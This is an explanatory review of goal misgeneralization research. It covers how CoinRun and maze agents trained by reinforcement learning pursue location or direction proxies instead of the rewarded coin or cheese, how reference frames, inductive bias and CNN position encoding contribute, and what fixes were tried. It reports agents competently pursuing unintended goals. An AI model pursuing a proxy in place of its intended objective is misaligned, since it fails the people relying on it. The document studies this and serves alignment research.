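# Location-based proxy goals and the reference frames in which agents represent goals

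## Goals, places and reference frames

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding certain outcomes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. This raises the question of what the agent had learned to aim for.

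The agent was evidently not pursuing the coin. It could have been pursuing the end of the level, which is a place, rightward movement, which is a direction, or the wall at the end, which is an object but not the rewarded one. Each of these is a possible proxy goal, an aim that earned nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. A location proxy is a proxy goal of reaching a fixed place, such as the top-right corner of a maze. A directional proxy is a proxy goal of moving one way with no particular end point. The designers wanted an object-identity goal, which is to reach a thing recognised by its appearance, wherever it is. All of these goals produce the same behaviour as long as the coin stays put, but different behaviour once something moves.

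### How the agents learn

At every time step the agent receives an observation, here a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and takes an action such as moving left or jumping. Its policy gives each available action a probability based on the image, and the program draws the next action from those probabilities. Reward is a number the game assigns, which in CoinRun is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely, without specifying what the reward was for.

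Since reward comes only at the end of a level, most actions have no immediate reward to learn from. The usual remedy is to train an actor, which is the policy, together with a critic, which estimates from the same image how much reward is still to come, with a small discount for delay. At the discount Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999 per step, a coin 100 steps away has a discounted value of 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05. Training makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate. The actor and critic in these agents share most of one network, but each has its own final part, so they can learn different proxies, as they did in CoinRun.

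CoinRun and the maze game that appears throughout the later sections both belong to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level, so researchers can train agents on one set of levels and test them on another. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had earlier introduced CoinRun for this purpose. One agent in that paper, trained on 100 levels, completed 99% of them but only 67% of new levels. When trained on 16,000 levels instead, it completed about 98% of both the training levels and new ones.

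That is a test for memorisation, and it draws the training and test levels from the same generator. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator for the test levels. Their agents had trained on 100,000 levels and coped well with new layouts, but they had never seen a coin in the middle of a level.

The networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and computes a number, called an activation, at each position. The activation is high where the patch under the filter matches the filter's pattern. Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid of activations, called a channel, and a layer has many channels. Later layers repeat the operation on the channels of earlier ones, usually at a coarser resolution. The maze network studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) has, midway through,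 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, and each activation corresponds to a patch of the image.

A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so a filter that detects coins will do so in any part of the image. This does not necessarily favour object-identity goals, because the dense layers that follow connect every cell of every channel to the output by a separate weight. A coin on the left can therefore affect the output quite differently from a coin on the right. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a feature in a CoinRun network that responded strongly to both coins and a small speed indicator painted in the top left of the image. The ambiguity did no harm, because coins never appear in the left half of the image in that game. Networks of this kind can represent an object's identity and location together and rely on either.

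### Competent failure

The CoinRun result is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation stays competent but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In the slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues compare this result with a case in which they corrupted the contrast of the agent's images, which they class as a failure of capability instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues also tested a CoinRun agent trained with the coin only at the end of the level. Their videos show the agent still dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, but it leaves the coin behind and scores zero when time runs out.

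A score of zero is the same number in both cases, so the score alone cannot separate them. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction with a small maze in which start and goal are both fixed during training. A policy may have memorised the route. Move its starting point and it gets stuck. Or it may have learned to find its way to the goal's old position from anywhere, in which case a new starting point causes no trouble, and moving the goal sends it, quite efficiently, to the wrong square. A robust policy handles both changes. (They also give a formal criterion for when behaviour counts as directed at a goal.)

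Showing goal misgeneralization therefore requires a distinguishing level, in which an agent that pursues the proxy goal earns less of the intended reward than one that pursues the intended goal. Moving the coin is not always enough, because an agent that ignores coins will still collect one that lies directly on the only route to the end of the level.

### Frames for stating a position

Words such as "place" and "right" have no definite meaning without a reference frame, which is the origin and axes used to specify a position or direction. An allocentric frame defines positions relative to the surroundings, regardless of where the agent is. An egocentric frame defines them relative to the agent's own position and heading. Because these agents work from images, there is also a screen-fixed frame, which defines positions by their location in the image the network receives.

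Take a map of 10 by 10 squares, with columns and rows numbered from 0 at the bottom left. The agent stands at (2, 3) and faces east. A piece of cheese lies at (6, 5), and the top-right corner is (9, 9). Those are allocentric coordinates. To restate them from the agent's point of view takes two operations, which Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, treat as separate design choices for simulated pedestrians. First subtract the agent's position:

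(6, 5) − (2, 3) = (4, 2)

The cheese is four squares east and two north of the agent. This description uses the agent's position as its origin but keeps the map's compass directions, so it is only partly egocentric. The second operation rotates the result by the agent's heading, which makes the description fully egocentric. For an agent facing east, the cheese is four squares ahead and two to the left, and the corner is seven ahead and six to the left.

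Suppose a still camera shows the map in the bottom-left corner of a picture 17 squares wide and 17 high, so that screen and map coordinates start out equal. The table gives the position of the cheese after different changes, each made separately to the starting arrangement. In the last row, the camera instead follows the agent, keeping it at the centre of the picture, square (8, 8).

| Frame | Start | Agent steps forward | Agent turns left | Whole map shifts 3 right, 1 up |
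|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocentric | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Agent as origin, map's axes | (4, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Egocentric | 4 ahead, 2 left | 3 ahead, 2 left | 2 ahead, 4 right | 4 ahead, 2 left |
| Screen-fixed, still camera | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (9, 6) |
| Screen-fixed, camera follows agent | (12, 10) | (11, 10) | (12, 10) | (12, 10) |

Shifting the whole map moves the agent, the cheese and the walls together, so the task stays the same. But if the camera stays still, every object appears at different pixels, and an agent that has tied its responses to pixel positions has to relearn them. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting drop in performance in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 13 Atari games, using lists of object coordinates instead of pixels, and then tested them on altered versions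 of the games. Agents given absolute coordinates lost 30% of their score, while agents given the same coordinates with the player's position subtracted lost 4%.

Papers in this literature use "egocentric" loosely. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) calls a view egocentric if the player's character stays at the same position in the image, and *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) uses the word for a grid redrawn so that the agent is always in the middle. Neither definition requires the picture to rotate when the agent turns, which matters here because CoinRun's picture does not rotate.

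### The cameras of the two games

In Procgen's Maze, the agent is a mouse that moves up, down, left or right to reach a piece of cheese. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) describes the image as a render of the full environment, with the mouse, the cheese and all the walls visible at every step. Cobbe and colleagues restrict the view to a patch around the mouse only in a special variant meant to test memory. In the ordinary game the camera is still, so positions on the screen match positions in the maze, and the maze's top-right corner occupies the same pixels throughout a level.

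The match is less exact between levels. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, and Mini and colleagues note that the game pads the smaller ones to fill a 25 by 25 grid. In a small maze, the last reachable square at the top right can be well away from the top-right corner of the picture, so "go to the top right" may refer to either place.

In the original CoinRun, the image is centred on the agent and the level scrolls past it, according to Cobbe and colleagues. The Procgen version that Langosco and colleagues modified does the same by default. This affects what "right" can mean, because the end of the level has no fixed position in the image. It enters at the right-hand edge and moves inward as the agent approaches. The image also doesn't show how far the agent has come, and these agents had no memory and saw one frame at a time. They could therefore detect the end of a level only by something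 visible there, such as the wall.

Rightward, by contrast, is available in every frame. It is the side of the picture where the coin appears when it is visible, the direction in which the level continues, and the name of a button. These three always agree because the picture does not rotate and the actions use the same axes as the screen. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), however, includes agents that see the world from their own heading but must choose moves by compass direction. Such an agent can have food straight ahead and still lack the information to choose the correct move, because its view does not show which way it is facing.

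A location proxy is therefore easier to learn in Maze, where a place is a fixed patch of pixels, than in CoinRun, where the agent has to recognise a place by a landmark. A directional proxy is easy to learn in both.

### Input, representation and behaviour

The reference frame of an agent's input, the frame of an internal representation and the frame in which the agent's behaviour is consistent are separate facts, and each requires different evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to infer an agent's goal from its camera view.

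The frame of the input can be read from the game's code, and it influences but does not determine what an agent learns. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) reports that an agent generalised better when its view of a grid world scrolled with it than when the view was fixed. Scrolling also hid parts of the room, so the researchers ran a control with a window large enough to keep everything in view, and concluded that the gain came from the frame, not the hiding. But an agent with a fixed view of the whole maze can still learn to reach cheese anywhere if the cheese moves around in training. Derstroff and colleagues point out that although their relative coordinates discard the player's absolute position, the static objects in most games can serve as landmarks. An agent that gets only relative positions can therefore still head for a fixed place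 by keeping track of where a wall is.

Identifying the frame of an internal representation requires measurements inside the network. A channel in a convolutional layer is a grid laid over the image, so any position it encodes starts out in screen coordinates. If the bright spot in a channel moves whenever the cheese moves, the channel encodes the cheese's position in those coordinates. Later layers could subtract the mouse's position from it, much as in the worked example, but the channel alone wouldn't show whether they do. Finding such a channel also doesn't establish that the agent's goal is the cheese. Mini and colleagues found channels of this sort in the network of an agent that often goes to the corner instead.

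The remaining option is to test the agent's behaviour by changing the world and seeing which description of that behaviour stays constant. If the agent in the worked example starts some runs at (2, 3) and others at (7, 1), with the cheese in various places, and always finishes at (9, 9), its end points are the same in map coordinates but its displacements, (7, 6) and (2, 8), differ. This is consistent with a goal of reaching the corner. It is equally consistent with a habit of going up and right until the walls stop it, and more runs on the same closed map cannot separate the two. Shifting the map three squares right and one up separates another pair of hypotheses. An agent that seeks the corner of the map will finish at (12, 10) on the screen, while one that seeks the old patch of pixels will head for (9, 9), which is now an ordinary square three columns short of the right-hand wall.

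## What the CoinRun and maze agents did

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin lay next to the end wall and touching the coin ended the level. Training took 200 million time steps, or about 30 hours on one graphics processor. In the test levels, the coin lay at a random spot the agent could reach. Agents trained from different random seeds all tended to run past it.

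### Random coins in 2% of levels

The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted dying or getting stuck as a capability failure, which they measured on levels like the training ones. They counted reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization, which they measured on levels with randomly placed coins. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

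Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, so the agents had plenty of contrary examples, but very little reward depended on them. An agent that pays no attention to coins still runs into many of them. If it gets about 55% of randomly placed coins this way, which is roughly what a later experiment found, its average loss from ignoring them is

0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09

points per level, out of a possible 10. Less than 1% of the reward was enough to change what the agents went for.

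### Coins collected by accident

Showing that an agent ignores the coin requires an estimate of how often it would hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated this by working out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, since an agent that can't see the coin can only touch it by chance.

Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin in training missed the coin and ran to the end slightly less often than an agent that could not see the coin. Seeing the coin therefore had some effect on them, though it may not have attracted them. Only runs that reach the end count as goal misgeneralization, so the count would also fall if an unfamiliar object in the middle of the level made the agent die or get stuck more often.

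In a paper also titled *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) quantified the accidental captures. They followed the same training recipe and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%, about 94% of the trained agent's rate.

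A simple model turns this into a rate of coin-seeking. Suppose that the agent goes for the coin in a share *s* of levels and always gets it, and that in the remaining levels it does as well as the baseline. Then

0.5913 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.5550

and *s* is 0.0363 / 0.4450, or about 8%. Sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 points, so luck in the choice of levels can't account for the gap.

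Even 8% is probably an overestimate. The baseline policy runs into monsters and lava that the trained agent avoids, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference. Some error may go the other way, since they also show a level in which the trained agent stays on the left, short of some monsters, and misses a nearby coin that a more reckless policy might have hit. Making the coin invisible is the better control in principle, because it prevents the agent from seeing the coin without changing the agent's skill, while the random baseline removes both sight and skill.

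In one level, the agent has reached the right-hand wall and jumps against it indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent. An agent trained with ACE, the method the paper proposes, turns back from the same position and gets the coin.

### A place for the critic, a direction for the actor

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately to find out whether the agent was heading for the end of the level or just heading right.

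Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, the critic's average estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The coin made no significant difference at any stage. During training the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so a critic could have predicted the reward from either, but this one relied on the end of the level.

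The researchers also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel of an image influences the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence, because the coin, monsters and buzzsaws occasionally stood out too. The researchers conclude only that the wall seems to matter more, so the coin may still have influenced the estimate.

To test the actor, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or turn back after overshooting, while an agent heading right should keep going. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. With a sample of that size, a true rate below about 97% is unlikely. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked at around time step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving right.

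The critic's estimates peak next to the wall, so its proxy is a place. The actor's proxy is a direction, because its behaviour has no end point and only "move right" describes it on both sides of the wall. Since the camera follows the agent, the critic can detect the end of a level only by its appearance. One could therefore equally say that the critic assigns high value to reaching a wall, which is an object, although Langosco and colleagues class this as a location proxy.

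The critic guides the actor's training but does not choose actions. During training the agent never got past the wall, so it could not be penalised for a tendency to keep going. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and add that an actor could fail in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The agent continued past the wall every time, although anyone inferring its goal from the critic's estimates would have expected it to stop there.

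A separate experiment suggests that the coin has little effect on the actor either. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained their own CoinRun agent and let it ask an expert for help whenever its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. Over 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, it asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. One interpretation in the paper is that the agent notices at the wall that the expected coin is missing. A more mundane explanation is that training levels ended at the wall, so the agent had almost no experience of standing there.

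Trinh and colleagues then trained two more networks to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. The first received the raw image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where good jumps tend to help wherever the coin is. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the test covers only one late layer, which might contain weak information about the coin that wasn't useful enough for the second network to learn. Such information would also fit better with the invisible-coin comparison, in which seeing the coin made a small difference.

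### Cheese in the corner

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the exact top-right corner of every training maze and at a random spot in each test maze. In the test mazes, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. They classify this as a location proxy, although a habit of going up and right would produce the same behavior in a closed maze.

The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese at a random spot in a square region at the top right, up to 16 squares on a side, so that the corner was a less reliable guide. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because the exact corner is already a poor guide to the cheese in a region of modest size.

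This is less surprising given what the larger regions rule out. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, an agent that goes to the exact corner and stops will often miss it, but one that goes to the top right and then looks for cheese never will. Training therefore contradicts the location proxy only over the last few squares, and location is still a perfect guide for the rest of the route. In CoinRun, by contrast, the randomly placed coins were rare but could be anywhere in the level.

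Mini and colleagues analysed the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with regions from 1 to 15 squares on a side. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. The other 13 were all less likely to reach the cheese the further it lay from the top-right corner, including the network for size 15, whose training region covers 36% of the largest maze's grid. These results come from only about 550 mazes per network. They show that location still influenced the agents, but not how often it determined what they did, because a network that nearly always reached the cheese could still have its few failures when the cheese was far from the corner.

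### What decided between cheese and corner

Mini and colleagues studied the network trained with the 5 by 5 region in most detail. They generated 10,000 mazes and ran the agent once in each. They kept only the mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, and discarded those with cheese in the 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239 runs. Procgen's mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path to any square, and the point where two paths diverge is unambiguous. The selection also excludes mazes in which the cheese lies on the way to the corner, which serves much the same purpose as the invisible coin in CoinRun.

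The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In the rest, it reached either the corner or neither location. Although this network is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, predicting that it would always go to the corner would be wrong most of the time. The sensible baseline for any prediction is therefore to guess "cheese" every time.

To do better, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression to turn a weighted sum of measurements into the probability that the agent gets the cheese. They fitted the weights on 80% of the runs and tested the predictions on the rest. They considered 11 measurements, most of them distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, either in a straight line or in steps along the maze's paths. Six of the 11 predicted the outcome better than the baseline when used alone.

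Many of these distances are correlated, so regression can give a measurement a misleading weight, even one with the wrong sign. The researchers therefore repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three measurements whose weights never changed sign. With these three, accuracy was 82.4%. All three weights were negative, meaning the agent was less likely to get the cheese when these distances were greater.

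| Predictor | Measured from | Accuracy on its own | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | A fixed place on the map | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | The point of choice | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | The point of choice | 76.1% | 81.7% |

The distance between the cheese and the top-right square is the same wherever the mouse stands. The other two distances are measured from the decision square, where the mouse has to choose its path. The first distance alone predicts the agent's behavior with 77.3% accuracy, the other two together with 75.9%, and all three with 82.4%. Predictions are therefore more accurate when they use both the cheese's location in the maze and its distance from the mouse.

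Removing either of the two distances measured from the decision square lowers the result by less than a point. Both may still matter, because their correlation is 0.886 and each can largely substitute for the other.

"Top right" could mean the corner of the maze or the corner of the picture, which differ in the smaller, padded mazes. One of the rejected measurements weakly suggests that the goal is tied to the maze. The distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the whole 25 by 25 grid predicted no better than the baseline, at 71.3%, while the distance to the maze's own top-right square did much better. This evidence is weak because distance from the grid's bottom left is a poor substitute for distance to its top right.

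The straight-line distances are also odd because a straight line can run through walls, which the mouse can't do. Peli Grietzer, who worked out these statistics with Alex Turner, points out that if an agent assigned one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounted both for delay, only the number of steps would matter. Yet the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square predicts the agent's choices better than the same distance in steps, which on its own gives only 73.2% accuracy.

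Correlations like these don't establish what causes the agent's choice, so Grietzer and Turner also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to move towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move rather than how often the agent reached the cheese, which matters because a longer path gives the agent more chances to stray at random even if its preference for the cheese is unchanged.

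The evidence for the third predictor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is weaker. Grietzer reports that edits to this distance were hard to make and gave mixed results, and that leaving it out did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The results are also mixed across networks trained on different region sizes. The weights for the map distance and the number of steps are negative in all 13 networks from size 3 to size 15, but the weight for the third predictor is negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. Mini and colleagues' statement that being visually close to the cheese activates pursuit of it rests largely on this predictor, so it is less well supported than the influence of the other two.

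Grietzer and Turner suggest that the pattern reflects what earned reward in training. The cheese was always near the top right, and the paths to the cheese and the corner nearly always parted inside the 5 by 5 region, so when the agent had to turn off towards the cheese, the cheese was almost always close to both the agent and the corner. In the test mazes the cheese is sometimes farther from one or both, and the agent's tendency to go for it weakens gradually as these distances grow.

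### Repetitions in other mazes

The corner result also holds outside Procgen and for a different corner. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) wrote a new maze game in which the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Their agents receive a 15 by 15 grid of yes-or-no values instead of a colour image, but use a similar network and the same training algorithm. With standard training and too few distinguishing levels, the agents scored poorly on test levels with the cheese elsewhere. They would have scored well if the reward had been for reaching the corner, so this was goal misgeneralization rather than a loss of competence.

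Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested how many distinguishing levels an agent needs. They varied the share of these levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in 10, and goal misgeneralization persisted until the share reached about 10%. In CoinRun, a share of 2% had made a similar difference, but they note that nobody had tried anything between zero and 2%. In a variant of their experiment where the proxy was a dish that usually lay in the same square as the cheese, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore depends on the game and the proxy.

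They also kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels succeeded at more of these positions. As in Mini and colleagues' mazes, an agent could follow the cheese to some positions but not others, so testing only one new position could easily give a misleading result.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case as goal misgeneralization that was probably a failure of capability. The agent trained in a small grid world with the goal always in the top-right corner and a patch of lava always in the same position. Its policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read, which showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, whereas an agent with a location proxy should still have found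 its way to the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training levels varied enough to teach robust skills. This agent saw only one fixed layout, so it more likely memorised a route than learned to seek the corner.

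## Why training favours a place over an object

If the cheese is in the top-right corner of every training maze, an agent that seeks cheese and an agent that seeks the corner take the same paths and earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known limit of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a goal from examples of behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every example, the program cannot determine from the examples which one is right, even if the goals would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

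Something else must determine which goal the agent learns, and it is probably not chance. If it were, agents trained from different random seeds would split between the two goals, but all the seeds that Langosco and colleagues tried led to the same kind of failure. The tendency of a network and its training method to reach one solution when the data allow several is usually called inductive bias. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard training can produce a proxy goal if levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, but their theorem deliberately leaves out inductive bias, so it cannot predict which goal an agent will learn.

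### Ease of learning

Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, because they depend on simpler features or because they are denser, meaning the agent achieves them more often. They did not test this separately.

In the maze game Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. One explanation is density: the agent may have learned to value keys because it picked them up sooner and more often than it earned rewards. Another is scarcity, since there were so few keys in training that each one was worth collecting. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

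In CoinRun, the coin is off screen until the agent nears the end of the level, so the agent has to learn to go right before it can see the coin. It hardly needs the image for this, because the last layer of an agent's network typically adds a constant to each action's score, and a higher constant for "right" favours that action in every frame. Once the agent reliably reaches the end of the level, it also touches the coin, so recognising the coin would add almost nothing to its reward.

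This explanation does not apply to the maze, where the cheese is always in view. Difficulty in recognising a small object cannot be the whole reason either. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, a single active cell in a separate input channel marks the cheese's position, yet the agents still learned to go to the corner when distinguishing levels were rare.

A fixed target leaves fewer cases to learn. In an open grid of 13 by 13 squares, an agent that always goes to the same corner needs a correct move for each of the other 168 squares. An agent that goes to cheese anywhere needs a correct move for each combination of its own square and the cheese's, or 169 × 168 = 28,392 moves. Networks do not store moves in a list, so these numbers only illustrate the difference.

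*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, proposes counting parameters instead. It suggests that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer of the network's parameters to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The remaining parameters can take any value, so more settings of the network implement the shorter goal, and training is more likely to find one of them. In a space of three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of possible settings, while fixing two leaves only a line, which training is less likely to reach.

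The post describes these ideas as guesses. It proposes experiments that were not run, such as retraining hundreds of slightly altered copies of a network to see how much the solutions vary. Its comparison is also biased, because the longer goal contains the shorter one and so must be more complicated. The designers of CoinRun wanted "go to the coin", and it isn't obvious that this takes more parameters than "go to the end of the level".

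A reader of the post suggested in a comment that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how complicated they are. That fits the account of CoinRun above, in which the agent learns to go right first and then has little reward left to gain by learning anything else. One could check this by testing copies of the agent saved at different points in training.

### Habits created by the policy

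An agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading cue. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, illustrates it with a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent starts at square 2 and observes which square it is on and whether it has the key. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without the key, and it loses 0.01 points for each step.

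The best policy is to go left for the key and then right to the door. An agent that follows this policy always has the key by the time it reaches square 3, so from there on it can ignore the key and rely on its location. If it starts a test at square 6 without the key, it goes straight to the door and earns nothing.

Suppose the agent at square 6 represents only its location. When it follows its policy, moving right from there always earns the point. If an experimenter puts the agent there, the same move earns the point only if the agent has the key. Suau and colleagues define a policy as confounding a representation when what the representation predicts along the agent's usual routes differs in this way from what happens under intervention.

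They trained agents in three small grid worlds, including a version of the corridor. Some used PPO, the algorithm Langosco and colleagues used, which learns only from the current policy's recent experience. These agents' scores in altered versions of the worlds rose, then fell as the agents settled on one route. The agents had apparently learned something that worked away from the usual route, then lost it.

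Other agents used DQN, an algorithm that also learns from a store of older experience. Their scores did not drop when the store held 100,000 experiences, but they did drop in a T-shaped maze when it held only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-shaped maze, but not in the corridor.

Policy confounding is therefore well supported in small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues cite signs of it in larger games, where agents relied on timers or their own previous actions. But it is not needed to explain the CoinRun result. Suau and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues built the misleading cue into the training levels. Even an agent that wandered at random would have found the coin only at the end of a level.

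The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the critic estimated. Suau's later paper proves that if the critic's estimate ignores the key, the advantage contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of the agent's visits to a square that have a particular combination of key and action. If the agent has the key and moves right on 98% of its visits to square 5, the factor for that combination is 0.02. For a combination that occurs on 1% of visits, it is 0.99. Rare cases that contradict the habit therefore get more weight. In three simple environments, agents trained with advantages coped with departures from their usual routes, while agents trained with unadjusted action values did not.

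PPO also uses advantages, so advantages alone were not enough to protect the agents in the 2023 experiments. Suau reports that batch size and the method of normalising advantages can make a considerable difference. Advantages can only amplify cases that occur in training. The CoinRun agents also trained with PPO, but their training levels contained no misplaced coins.

### How a convolutional network registers absolute position

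To learn a location proxy, a network has to register where on the screen something is. Its convolutional filters use the same weights everywhere, so position can affect the agent's actions only if some part of the network treats cells differently. This happens at the edges of the image and in the dense layer.

At the edge of an image, part of the filter hangs over the side. Networks usually fill the missing pixels with zeros, which is known as zero padding. Take a row of five identical pixels and a filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours. Two passes of the filter give

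(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) → (2, 3, 3, 3, 2) → (5, 8, 9, 8, 5)

The row had no features, but each number now depends on how far its cell is from the nearest end. A filter that copies only the left-hand neighbour gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) after one pass and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) after two, which also distinguishes left from right.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks that had learned to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained a small extra layer to turn its activations into a map that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph shows. The rank correlation with the correct map was 0.93 for ResNet and 0.74 for VGG, an older network. The extra layer reached only 0.01 when it worked directly from the photographs. Removing the zero padding from VGG lowered its correlation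 to 0.38.

A network can contain such information without relying on it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested for reliance with images of a red and a green block. The network had to report which block was on the left. In training, images with red on the left had their blocks near the top, and images with green on the left had them near the bottom. A network with ordinary zero padding got 99.8% right on test images with the same arrangement, but only 8.4% when top and bottom were swapped. With wider padding, which makes every part of the filter pass over every pixel, the network got 89.7% right in both tests.

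This result closely parallels a location proxy. Location happened to agree with the correct answer, and the network relied on it almost entirely. Removing the network's access to location removed the shortcut but lowered its score on the ordinary test by about 10 points.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that convolution without padding prevents a network from encoding position. Yet Kayhan and van Gemert's unpadded network did worst of all, falling from 100% to 0.2%. The two studies probably measured different things. Without padding, a featureless image produces the same number in every cell, so the activations contain no map of position. But the filter still covers an object at the edge from fewer positions than one in the middle, and a network can use that difference.

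Later papers still offer zero padding as an explanation. In *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding*, Mukai and Yamanaka (2023) replaced the zeros with values learned in training, and their network became more accurate and less sensitive to shifts. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) applies the same mechanism to image generators, where the zeros in a patch indicate how close it is to the border.

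Edge effects also reach far into an image. One of Kayhan and van Gemert's networks could still distinguish top left from bottom right with a 128-pixel border on every side, and Procgen's images are only 64 pixels wide.

The dense layer makes position available more directly because it has separate weights for every cell. In the standard version of Impala, the network design that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the convolutional layers end in 32 channels of 8 by 8 cells, and the dense layer has 256 outputs. The cell in the top-right corner therefore has 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights of its own. The dense layer holds 83.76% of the network's 626,256 parameters, according to *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025).

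Trumpp and colleagues replaced the 64 cells of each channel with their average, which discards most of the information about position. Their agents did better on new Procgen levels, especially in games with a still camera. In CoinRun, where the camera follows the agent, the original network did better early in training on the easy setting, but this advantage faded on the hard one. These experiments tested ordinary generalisation, with rewards in their usual places. A more direct test would train the averaging network with the cheese always in the corner, then move the cheese and see whether the agent goes to the corner less often than one with the original network. The tendency might not vanish, because the zero padding would remain.

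An agent with access to position can learn a location proxy, but that access does not fully explain why it would, since the same cells and weights also carry the position of the cheese. That access explains less about CoinRun, where the agent can go right without using position.

### Extra copies of the dish

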